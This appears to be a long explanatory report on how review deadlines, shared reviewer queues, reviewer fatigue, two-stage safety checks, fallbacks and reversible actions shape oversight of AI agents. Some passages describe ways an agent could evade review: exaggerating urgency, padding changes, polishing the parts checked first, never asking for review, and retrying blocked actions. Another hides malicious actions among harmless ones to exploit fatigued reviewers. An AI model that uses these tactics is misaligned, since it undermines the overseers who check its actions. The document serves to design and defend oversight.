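Suppose that 80 of every 100 proposed changes are routine and take 30 seconds to review, while the other 20 are hard and take 70 seconds. The deadline is 60 seconds. A verdict that arrives on time is worth $10 more than the fallback on a routine change and $500 more on a hard one (all the figures are invented). The operator sees that 80% of verdicts arrive on time and that the average gain is $108, and so expects 80% of $108, or $86.40, per change. The actual gain is $8 per change, because every review of a hard change misses the deadline.

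This can also distort the stopping rule. If the operator estimates the value of deeper review only from reviews that met the deadline, deeper review will seem to be worth about $10, and the operator may cut the depth further. It would be better to run a sample of past cases to completion, record each verdict and its arrival time, and score the action that would have taken place under each possible deadline. The model should be told the real deadline in at least some of these tests, since knowing it might change the model's answers. When Barazandeh and colleagues tried this, the delivered gain changed by at most 0.02, though the data could not rule out changes of up to 0.048.

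Such a test may show that the best reviewer depends on the deadline. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Sonnet in fast mode delivered the most value in the four-model comparison, 0.284 per decision. Opus at standard speed delivered only 0.047, though its answers would have been worth 0.454 if they had all arrived in time. With deadlines of four seconds or more, Opus with faster output was the best choice, at twice the price per token. However, measuring value and time together did not always affect this choice. Barazandeh and colleagues compared the two methods in 42 cases, varying the deadline and how much a sample was worth. The net value was the same in 38 cases, and chance could explain the differences in the other four.

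An operator who doesn't know which cases are hard can request a fast and a thinking answer at the same time and use the thinking answer if it arrives by the deadline. On recorded answers, this approach delivered 0.0077 more per decision than the better single mode, averaged over five deadlines, and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

### When the server is busy

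The time a level of review takes can change from minute to minute. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on one graphics processor and sent it bursts of requests with a 45-second deadline.

| | 8 requests at once | 56 requests at once |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 140 tokens a second | 438 tokens a second |
| Speed of each thinking answer | 35.8 tokens a second | 17.4 tokens a second |
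| Average arrival of thinking answers | 39.4 seconds | 87.4 seconds |
| Thinking answers usable and on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |

The busy server had three times the throughput, but almost every thinking answer arrived too late to be useful. Queues caused only a small part of the delay. About 40 of the 48 extra seconds came from the server generating tokens more slowly. The fast answers were only seven tokens each, and all of them arrived in time under both loads.

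A stopping rule should therefore use the server's current speed rather than an average from past tests, because a rule based on an idle server would allow too much review on a busy one. If each level of the example review took 40 seconds instead of 20, the second level would add 60 units, but its delay would subtract 80 at 2 units a second. The operator should then stop at depth 1 instead of depth 2.

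### When the system under review affects the stopping rule

An agent that can influence the inputs to a stopping rule can influence how closely its work is examined. It could exaggerate the urgency of its request. In the example review, a claim that waiting loses more than 5 units a second would end the review at depth 0. It could pad a change with irrelevant code, which slows every level, as a busy server does. Or it could make the parts that reviewers check first look especially clean, so that the next level seems unlikely to find anything. Even without a deliberate plan, an agent may learn habits with the same effect if training rewards it for getting changes approved quickly.

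Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, study a case in which the agent has even more influence. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The person can change the action only if the agent asks. They prove that, under certain conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent cannot make the person worse off. The main condition is that when either side improves its own result by changing its behavior, a component common to both sides' incentives rises by the same amount. The result also requires an assumption about the burden of asking.

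In a simulated grid with patches of lava, an agent learned to ask for help near the lava, and a simulated person learned to intervene there. Together they avoided the lava completely, even though the person could only choose a random move that did not enter it. Overman and Bayati also trained two language models in these roles on realistic tasks with software tools, and this training reduced safety violations.

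The guarantee depends on conditions that a real agent's incentives may not satisfy, so the designer has to make sure they do. The model also covers only agents that fail unintentionally. An agent trying to escape control could avoid review by never asking for it.

An operator can limit an agent's influence over when review stops by estimating the cost of delay from business records or monitoring systems that the agent cannot edit. The operator can also set a minimum review depth for irreversible actions, regardless of any claimed urgency, and use the fallback if time runs out. If a change is unusually long, the operator can split it into smaller requests instead of stopping review early. Random full reviews, like those used to audit a distilled overseer, can also test the stopping rule. If they overturn many more verdicts on one agent's work than the rule predicted, that agent's work needs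 a higher minimum depth until someone finds out why.

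## Sharing reviewers among many urgent decisions

So far, we have assumed that each review has its own models and people. In practice, many agents send requests to the same reviewers, so a review that takes 50 seconds may first have to wait two minutes. The operator has to decide which requests go first and what to do when there are too many.

### Earliest deadline first

Suppose three requests reach a machine at the same moment, and the machine runs one review at a time. All times are in seconds, and the figures are invented.

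| Request, in order of arrival | Length | Due at | Finishes, in arrival order | Finishes, by earliest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 160 | 30 | 150 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 80 (late) | 50 |
| C | 70 | 120 | 150 (late) | 120 |

Running the reviews in arrival order makes two of the three verdicts late. If the machine always runs the review with the nearest deadline, none is late, although the total work is the same. Engineers call this rule earliest deadline first.

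If any order of reviews meets all the deadlines, doing them in order of deadline does too. Suppose an order meets all the deadlines but puts one review just before another that is due sooner. If we swap the two, the review due sooner finishes earlier, and the other finishes when the pair used to finish. That time met the earlier deadline, so it also meets the later one. Repeating such swaps puts all the reviews in deadline order without making any of them late.

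Liu and Layland (1973), in *Scheduling Algorithms for Multiprogramming in a Hard-Real-Time Environment*, proved a similar result for tasks that recur on one processor. Let task i take time Cᵢ and recur every Tᵢ, with each run due before the next request. Earliest deadline first meets every deadline if and only if

C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + … + Cₘ/Tₘ ≤ 1.

Each fraction is the share of the processor's time that one task needs, so the rule works right up to the point where the processor is always busy.

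Fixed priorities do worse than earliest deadline first. In an example adapted from the paper, a machine has to check one log every 3 minutes, a second every 4 and a third every 5, and the first two checks take a minute each. The third check can take at most one minute if the operator gives the logs a fixed ranking, but just over two with earliest deadline first. For a large set of tasks, even the best fixed ranking may miss deadlines once the tasks need more than about 70% of the processor's time.

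The theorem assumes that requests arrive at regular intervals, that each task always takes the same time, and that the processor can interrupt one task to run another. Liu and Layland describe the first two assumptions as the hardest to defend, and say their analysis does not hold without them. AI agents usually send requests at irregular intervals. Interruptions are a problem when the reviewer is a person. If a 10-second case due in 30 seconds arrives when someone has just begun a 70-second review, the new case will be late unless they stop the review. They may then have to reread the first case from the beginning.

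As with the stopping rule, the agent under review should not supply the deadline, because it could then always move itself to the front of the queue.

### When there is too much work

Suppose there is a fourth request, D, which takes 30 seconds and is due at 55 seconds. Earliest deadline first then runs D, B, C and A, which finish at 30, 80, 150 and 180 seconds. Three of the four are late.

No order could have met all four deadlines, because B and D together need 80 seconds of work in the first 60. But the rule also makes C and A late, because the machine spends 50 seconds on B after B can no longer finish on time. If the operator had dropped B at the 30-second mark, C would have finished at 100 seconds and A at 130, both on time. The scheduler should therefore check, before starting each review, whether that review can still meet its deadline.

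Dropping D instead would also keep the other three on time. Earliest deadline first orders decisions only by deadline, so the operator also needs an estimate of each verdict's value to choose between B and D.

### A short check for every case

The operator can give a case less time instead of dropping it. Garvey and Lesser (1993), in *A Survey of Research in Deliberative Real-Time Artificial Intelligence*, describe imprecise computation, in which each task has a mandatory part that must always finish and an optional part that improves the result if there is time. *Approximation algorithms for imprecise computation tasks with 0/1 constraint* argues that when a system is saturated, running part of every task is often better than abandoning some tasks completely.

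Suppose the first 10 seconds of each review produce a rough verdict and the rest improves it. If the machine starts with the four mandatory checks, they finish at 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, so every case has a rough verdict before the first deadline at 55. The machine can then complete C at 100 seconds and A at 120, but it doesn't have time to finish B or D.

A better order is possible because C and A are not urgent. The machine can check D and B by 20 seconds, finish D at 40, and then review C in full by 110 and A by 140. Three cases get a complete review, and only B is left with a rough verdict. But A has no verdict for the first two minutes, which matters if its deadline might move earlier.

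Researchers measure the loss as total error, the amount of time needed for the optional work that the machine leaves undone. It is 60 seconds in the first plan and 40 in the second. Both plans either finish an optional part or skip it, which suits a review tree because a half-finished level produces no usable result. Garvey and Lesser report that reasonably fast methods can find the best plan under this all-or-nothing condition in special cases, such as when all the tasks are ready at once.

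When requests keep arriving, the operator must plan without knowing what comes next. Baruah and Hickey prove in *Competitive on-line scheduling of imprecise computations* that a scheduler in this position can do arbitrarily worse than one that knows the future. They also give a method whose performance is guaranteed for a common class of tasks, under certain assumptions.

The mandatory check has to be good enough to act on. If a 10-second check misses most dangerous changes, giving one to every case only makes the system appear to meet its deadlines. The mandatory checks alone can also overload the machine, which can run only six a minute.

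### Reviews that run on many machines

A review tree can use several machines at once, so adding up the lengths of the reviews no longer shows whether they will all meet their deadlines. Engineers instead check this in advance with a calculation called a schedulability test.

Chen and Agrawal (2014), in *Capacity Augmentation Bounds for Parallel DAG Tasks under G-EDF and G-RM*, give a test for recurring tasks whose steps form a graph, like the steps of the example review. It needs only the work and the critical path of each task. Two conditions are unavoidable:

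- The tasks' shares of processor time (work divided by the interval between requests) add up to no more than the number of machines.
- Each task's critical path is no longer than its deadline.

The second condition explains why no number of machines could finish the example review within the online shop's one-minute deadline.

Meeting both conditions does not guarantee that every review meets its deadline, because steps from different reviews can delay one another. Chen and Agrawal prove that earliest-deadline-first scheduling, applied to all the machines together, meets every deadline if the machines are about 2.618 times as fast as the two conditions require. An operator can apply this result without faster machines by dividing both limits by 2.618.

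Suppose three teams each submit one example review every five minutes, and each review is due before that team's next one. Together the reviews take 3 × 1,060 = 3,180 seconds of work every 300 seconds, so the operator needs at least 11 machines (3,180/300 = 10.6). With 28 machines, the test guarantees that every review meets its deadline. The critical path is also within the test's limit, since 70 seconds is less than 300/2.618, or about 115 seconds.

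Federated scheduling, which reserves machines for each large task, can guarantee the deadlines with fewer machines. *Federated scheduling for stochastic parallel real-time tasks* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2014) reports that this lowers the factor from 2.618 to 2. By Graham's bound, five machines are enough to finish one example review in five minutes, so reserving five for each of three teams takes 15. A shared pool of 15 might also meet the deadlines, but the test can't confirm it. However, reserved machines sit idle between reviews and can't help another team that suddenly has two urgent changes.

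An operator can also apply the critical-path condition to each request when its turn comes. A review with a two-minute deadline that has already waited 55 seconds has 65 seconds left, which is enough for depth 2 but not for depth 3. Barazandeh and colleagues found that a busy server generates every answer more slowly, so the step times should come from a fully loaded system.

### People as a queue

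When cases go to a person, most of the delay can come from waiting for that person to be free. Suppose one reviewer takes an average of five minutes per case and can therefore handle 12 an hour. If λ is the number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle, the average time from a request to its verdict is

average total time = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

| Cases per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average total time | Cases that take over 30 minutes |
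|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 61% |

Going from 10 cases an hour to 11 doubles the average. At 12 or more, the queue grows without limit.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of one another, that the reviewer takes them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with most reviews short and a few very long. It gives a long-run average, so it does not describe a sudden burst of cases. Under the same assumptions, the last column gives the share of cases that take longer than t hours, which is e^(−(μ − λ)t).

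Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any spread of review times:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time.

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, and c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The exponential distribution has c² = 1. If every case took exactly five minutes, c² would be 0, and the average total time at 11 cases an hour would fall from 60 minutes to 32.5.

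Variation can cancel out the benefit of faster work. In an illustration by Bartolucci and Vivo, people take an hour to do a task by hand, with little variation. With AI drafts, they average 51 minutes, but they miss some errors that later take a long time to repair. If one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes for manual work and 42 with AI. When the team is busy, the wait is shorter with AI because the saving in average time matters more. An operator should therefore record how much review times vary, and include later repairs in those times.

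Adding a second reviewer can cut the average total time by far more than half. At 11 cases an hour, it falls from 60 minutes to 6.3 if both reviewers take cases from the same queue. If each has a separate queue with half the cases, the average is 9.2 minutes, because one reviewer can be idle while cases wait for the other.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) is a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run. It recommends comparing the expected wait with how long the action can still be undone. In the paper's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more goes to a manager, and the system denies it if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. If the wait is too long, the paper's remedies include adding staff and blocking that type of action outright.

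But many cases can miss the time limit even when the average meets it. At six cases an hour, the average total time in the table is exactly ten minutes, yet 37% of cases take longer. In practice the share would be slightly lower, because denied orders leave the queue. Besanson also suggests sending cases to people earlier. This gives each case more time but also sends more cases to the queue, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere.

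Each case also delays the ones behind it. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) counts this delay as a congestion cost that rises at least in proportion to the number of cases in the system. A borderline case may therefore be worth a person's time when the queue is short but not when it is long.

### Reviewers who check less

The queue formulas treat every review as equally good, but people may check less carefully when they are busy. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, this is a rational response. A reviewer checks a draft only if the probability that it contains an error is above

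θ/(κK),

where θ is the cost that an hour of checking imposes on the rest of the queue, κ measures how quickly checking removes risk, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ and with it the threshold. In one calculation, they made risky drafts more common, and the threshold rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would skip more drafts just when more of them deserved attention.

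Fatigue has a similar effect. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a system in which a language model gives each action of a coding agent a risk score. Actions with low scores run immediately, and the rest go to a person. The simulated person catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the share caught falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the person catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review and 20% from the 65th onward.

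Turan used 125 actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and varied the share sent to the reviewer. The table compares the best share with sending all 125.

| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through, at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through, if all go to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
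| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was always worse than sending about two thirds of them. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25, if the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. If it sent only 26%, the attack always failed until there were about 100 harmless actions.

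These results follow from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured, and that doesn't include recovery after a break. One person labeled all the actions. Three language models playing different reviewers also labeled them, and agreed only moderately. Turan presents the pattern as the finding, not the exact percentages.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an August 2026 announcement about its coding agent, reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic also ran a test with dangerous commands. According to the website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier caught 89%. Anthropic used the comparison to justify changing its own product, so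 an independent test would be valuable.

The decline supports the direction of Turan's curve but not its starting point. On that curve a fresh reviewer catches everything, but the people in Anthropic's test missed about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so rest alone would not have made them reliable.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a slower change in people who review code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned which agent changes were safe, and approval rates do not show how many mistakes they missed. But in interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described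 clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

Asking reviewers fewer, larger questions may help. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a plan than with each of its many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue.

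### Choosing what to give up

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that "oversight saturation", or reviewer overload, can begin long before a failure reveals it. If reviewers respond to a growing queue by approving faster, the delay stays short while the reviews get worse. An operator should therefore track the time spent on each case as well as queue length, and occasionally insert a change with a known fault to see whether reviewers catch it.

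Suppose agents send 14 cases an hour to the reviewer who can handle 12. The backlog grows by about two cases an hour, or 16 in a working day. The operator has four options, with times calculated from the same queue formulas as before.

| Option | Average total time | Sign that it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse four cases an hour | 30 minutes | Many cases reach the reviewer too late for even the shortest useful review |
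| Slow the agents to 10 cases an hour | 30 minutes | The backlog grows all day, not just in bursts, and the actions can wait |
| Cut the average review to 3 minutes | 10 minutes | On past cases, the longer review rarely changed the verdict |
| Add a second reviewer | 7.6 minutes | Most of the delay is waiting, or reviewers miss more planted faults late in a shift |

Refusing a case means using the fallback action immediately instead of after a useless wait, so refusal is safe only if the fallback action is safe. The operator should choose which cases to refuse by their value, because refusing whatever arrives last would let an agent crowd out important cases with trivial ones.

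Slowing the agents preserves the quality of review without adding staff. A simple way is to allow each agent only one waiting request, so an agent that produces changes faster than anyone can review them has to stop until the reviewer catches up. This is unsuitable for responding to a network intrusion, where the attacker sets the pace.

A small cut in review time can still leave long delays. Reducing the average review from five minutes to four would let the reviewer handle 15 cases an hour, but with 14 arriving each hour, the average total time would still be an hour. For machine reviews, the operator can lower the depth instead. If the example review stops at depth 2, the same machines can handle about four times as many cases.

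Adding a second reviewer gives the fastest decisions of any option in the table, but it takes the longest to arrange because someone has to hire or train that person. In the meantime, the operator can combine the other options, for example by slowing agents whose work can wait and shortening reviews only for actions that are easy to undo.

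## Acting before the full review is finished

Even with plenty of reviewers, some reviews take longer than the decision can wait. The example review needs at least 70 seconds, so an operator who has only 30 seconds must act before it finishes. The operator can put a fast check in front of the full review, use a fallback action, take a limited or reversible first step, act now and review later, or combine these approaches.

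### A fast check before a slow one

Suppose a fast check takes t₁ seconds and looks at every action. It clears most of them and sends a share p to a slower check, which takes t₂. Cleared actions wait t₁ and the others wait t₁ + t₂, so the average delay is

(1 − p) × t₁ + p × (t₁ + t₂) = t₁ + p × t₂.

If a two-second check runs before the 70-second example review and sends on 5% of actions, the average wait is 2 + 0.05 × 70 = 5.5 seconds. Out of every 100 actions, 95 wait 2 seconds and five wait 72. With a 60-second deadline, every action sent on is late, even though the average is well below the limit.

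The operator can start both checks together and cancel the slow one if the fast one clears the action. Doubtful cases then wait 70 seconds instead of 72. The average work per action rises only from 55 seconds to 57, because the example review uses just one machine for its first two seconds.

The share p can rise suddenly, for instance during an attack. *Parallax* (2026) describes a check in which simple rules settle most ordinary actions in under a millisecond. In a test of 279 attacks, the rules handled only 43, and the slower tiers typically took about two seconds.

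If the second stage is a person, a larger p also makes t₂ longer. Suppose agents propose 100 actions an hour and the reviewer can handle 12. The earlier queue formula gives an average t₂ of 10 minutes if 6% of actions go to the reviewer, and an hour if 11% do. The average delay per action rises from 0.6 minutes to 6.6, though p less than doubles.

### What the fast check misses

The slow check never sees a dangerous action that the fast check clears. If the fast check misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions, and the slow check misses a share m₂ of those it receives, the two together catch

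(1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂).

This can never exceed 1 − m₁, however good the slow check is.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on its coding agent. The first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasons about whatever the first flags.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
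| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. The 17% estimate is rough because it comes from only 52 real actions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported better results on other tests, including the 89% of planted commands mentioned earlier. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

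A two-stage check works if the fast stage rarely misses anything serious and the doubtful cases can wait for the slow stage. Those that can't wait need a safe fallback. Random audits, like those used to check a distilled overseer, can show what the fast stage misses.

### Measured checks

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, timed their small model, which checks each action an agent proposes and decides whether to execute it, refer it to a person or refuse it. Over 277 steps, the check took 1.57 seconds a step and the agent took 3.75, so a 20-step task would take 106 seconds instead of 75. Llama Guard, which outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", took 0.15 seconds, but a person who receives its warning has to work out the reason.

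On services it had seen in training, Safety Sentry refused 93% of the actions it should have refused and executed 5% of the actions it should have asked about. On an email service it had not seen in training, it executed 8% of the actions it should have asked about. It also asked about 16% of the actions it could have executed without asking, up from 5% on the familiar services.

An operator can change how often the model asks without retraining it. If p_E and p_A are the probabilities it gives to "execute" and "ask", it executes an action it has not refused when

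p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ.

A higher threshold τ sends more cases to people. The total of the two kinds of error was lowest at τ = 0.78 for a password store and τ = 0.38 for a customer support system.

The 1.57 seconds exclude the wait for a person's answer. As an invented example, if the model refers 2% of steps to a person who takes five minutes to answer each one, the average delay is 1.57 + 0.02 × 300 ≈ 7.6 seconds per step. A faster model could save at most 1.57 of those seconds.

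Debate is slower than a single model but may still be fast enough for the second stage. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured how much time different checks added to safe tasks in a robot simulator. Fixed rules added practically no time, specially trained single models added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task, and a debate among several models added 9.72 seconds. The slowest check, which reasoned before every movement, added 22.81 seconds.

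A check can also run while a model is still writing. *SentGuard* (2026) checks text one sentence at a time, and each check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model pauses for each check, a typical answer of 16 short sentences takes 0.58 seconds longer. If the model keeps writing during the checks, and each sentence takes longer to write than to check, only the last check adds delay.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

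*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system meant to stop people from extracting dangerous information, such as instructions for making chemical weapons, from Anthropic's models. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces internally as it writes. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate model examines it, and the system combines the two scores.

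In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe flagged about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all exchanges. An earlier version of the safeguard refused 0.38%. Anthropic explains that more false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a flagged exchange goes to a better judge instead of being refused outright.

The formula for average delay also works for average compute. In an earlier two-stage version, the first model used about a third as much compute as the second and sent on about 10% of exchanges. If the second model uses 1 unit, the average is 1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The probe uses almost no compute, so the newer system averages about 0.055 × 1 = 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Compared with running one large classifier on every exchange, the saving is about fortyfold.

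These figures measure computation and refusal rates, not delays. Cutting computation fortyfold does not make the verdict arrive 40 times sooner, and an exchange that goes to the second stage still has to wait for that stage to finish.

### When no verdict arrives in time

A fallback is safe if it does little harm for as long as the review might take and the system can start it without another decision. Keeping the old version of a program usually meets both conditions. A fallback fails if the harm grows during the wait, or if one event triggers it in many places at once, as when Waymo's cars all stopped to ask for confirmation.

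A costly fallback also changes how sure the operator needs to be before acting. In the earlier example, where approval gained $1,000 or lost $10,000 and rejection cost nothing, the operator had to be about 91% sure that the change was safe. Suppose that rejecting the change now costs $4,000 because it would have repaired a serious fault. If q is the probability that the change is safe, approving is better when

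1,000 × q − 10,000 × (1 − q) > −4,000,

which means q must be above about 55%. An operator who is 70% sure after a fast check should approve the change in the second case but not in the first. A cheaper fallback, such as a spare server that takes over while the faulty one is offline, would let the operator be stricter again.

When the check blocks an action in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, so a false alarm usually requires only one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to a person, or ends the process if nobody is available.

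But repeated attempts also give a dangerous action more chances to get past the check. If an agent tries three versions of the action, and the check has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because a check that catches one version is likely to catch a similar one. If the check blocks one attempt, an operator could send the second attempt at the same goal straight to the full review.

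Stopping a process can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in both databases and some in neither.

### Limited and reversible first steps

An agent can avoid leaving changes half-finished by first making them in a copy. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an agent changes a private copy of its files, while messages and other outside actions wait in an outbox. The system then checks everything together. If the check passes, the system applies the changes and sends the messages. If the check fails or times out, the system discards them. Half of these rollbacks took less than 4.17 milliseconds.

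The agent can therefore keep working during a slow review, as long as nothing has to leave the copy. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the system on 45 risky tasks of their own design, and it stopped all 45 before any harm occurred. Versions of existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the harmful action had taken effect. The researchers also report that tasks took about a quarter less time than without the system, but this excludes time spent waiting for approval. The method cannot help if the outside action itself is urgent, such as sending a payment before a bank closes.

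An operator can also limit the size of the first step. If a faulty release would cost the online shop $1,000 a minute, giving it to 2% of customers reduces the loss to about $20 a minute, or at most $200 during a ten-minute review. This works only if the harm is proportional to the number of customers, and a release that publishes the database password does the same damage at 2%. Running two versions side by side can also cause new faults, as happened at Knight Capital when one of its eight servers kept the old code.

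### Which actions someone can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

| Class | Can someone undo it? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to undo | Act |
| Restorable | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
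| Hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | No | Never act without permission |

They set three conditions for an exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public message fails the third condition because people may have read it.

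Compensation is a weaker remedy, in which each step of a task has a matching step that reverses it. If the task fails, the system runs the reversing steps in the opposite order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel first, then the flight, and pay any cancellation fees. *POLAR* (2026) traces the use of compensation in software to a 1987 proposal called the Saga pattern, which newer agent systems have adapted.

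Many actions have no remedy. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list covers 536 tools that agents use, of which 203 can change something. They classify 115 of those 203 as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. These classifications are their own judgments, made with AI assistance, and one of the researchers later moved many of the tools to a more severe class. An operator should therefore test whether an action is reversible instead of relying on its description.

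### Acting first and reviewing later

Reviewing an action after it is taken is safe if the damage in the meantime is tolerable and the operator can still undo the action when the verdict arrives. The action must stay reversible for longer than the queue, the review and the reversal take together. For example, Claude Code edits files inside a project without waiting for its safety check, because developers can review the edits afterwards and restore earlier versions. If the operator relies on retraining instead, the stakes must also be low in Christiano's sense.

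The main danger is that other people build on the action before anyone reviews it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited another paragraph. In all four test files, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the other person's work. A method that merged the versions kept the later work. When both edits were on the same line, the method left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

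Databases had the same problem. Deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared it with the original would have missed the deleted row.

Reviewing an action later also requires a record of what it affected. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Few systems record which later decisions depended on a bad piece of information, so an operator who discovers the bad information may not know what to repair.

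### When the action is urgent and irreversible

Decisions are hardest when the action is irreversible, the fallback has serious drawbacks and the review is too slow. An operator can sometimes replace the irreversible action with a reversible one. Disabling a suspicious account stops an intruder about as well as deleting it, and someone can enable it again. Moving files to a locked folder instead of deleting them lets an agent continue its work and preserves the files.

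If there is no such substitute, the slow review has to happen in advance. A hospital can decide before any attack which signs of intrusion justify cutting off its patient records server, and who may order it. During the attack, someone only has to check whether those signs are present. This fails if the case differs from the ones the hospital prepared for. The operator then has to compare the risks as in the $4,000 example, using the best verdict available.

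### Agents under a running clock

The closest experiments on acting during unfinished reasoning come from games. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which has three games that keep running while a model reasons. In Freeway the agent crosses lanes of traffic, in Snake it collects food that soon disappears, and in Overcooked it cooks with a partner. If the agent has no move ready, by default it keeps going in the same direction or, in Overcooked, stands still.

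The researchers compared three kinds of agent:

- The reactive agent uses a model that answers quickly and makes one move at a time.
- The planning agent uses a model that reasons at length and then produces a series of moves.
- The combined agent runs both models at once. Near the end of each step, the quick one looks at the current state of the game and at the slow one's unfinished reasoning, then chooses a move.

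The games advanced each time a model had produced a set number of tokens, from 32,000 at the lowest time pressure to 4,000 at the highest. Scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were averaged over the three games. As time pressure rose, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 and the combined agent's from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent's score hardly changed with time pressure, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, while the combined agent's fell from 0.88 to 0.50.

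The planning agent failed because its plans were out of date. In one game of Snake, it worked out a route while the snake kept moving, then followed the route into a wall. Cutting off its reasoning at the time limit did not solve this, because it usually had no useful move ready by then.

Wen, Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison in real time, with six minutes for each step:

| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
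|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Combined | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Delay was still a problem for newer models in October 2026, even though they may need much less than six minutes per move. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 180 tasks in six types of game. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds to respond, and Jev, a model that chooses from a list of moves, took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 and Jev scored 13.51. Speed alone was not enough, since no model averaged more than 16.62.

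Pan and colleagues then used the slow model as a teacher. Between games, it analyzed Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games and wrote instructions for Jev. The researchers kept only new instructions that raised the score on separate tasks. After two rounds, Jev scored 24.19 without help during play. Like a distilled overseer, Jev benefited from slow reasoning done in advance, though here only its instructions changed.

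In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (November 2026) trained a small model under real-time conditions. They tested it on Frogger, a road-crossing game, and Snake. The table shows the share of the available reward it earned on familiar Snake tasks as they added training techniques one at a time.

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
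| Game pauses while the model thinks | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps running | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Model also sees changes while it thinks | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Clock also speeds up gradually during training | 0.94 | 0.85 |

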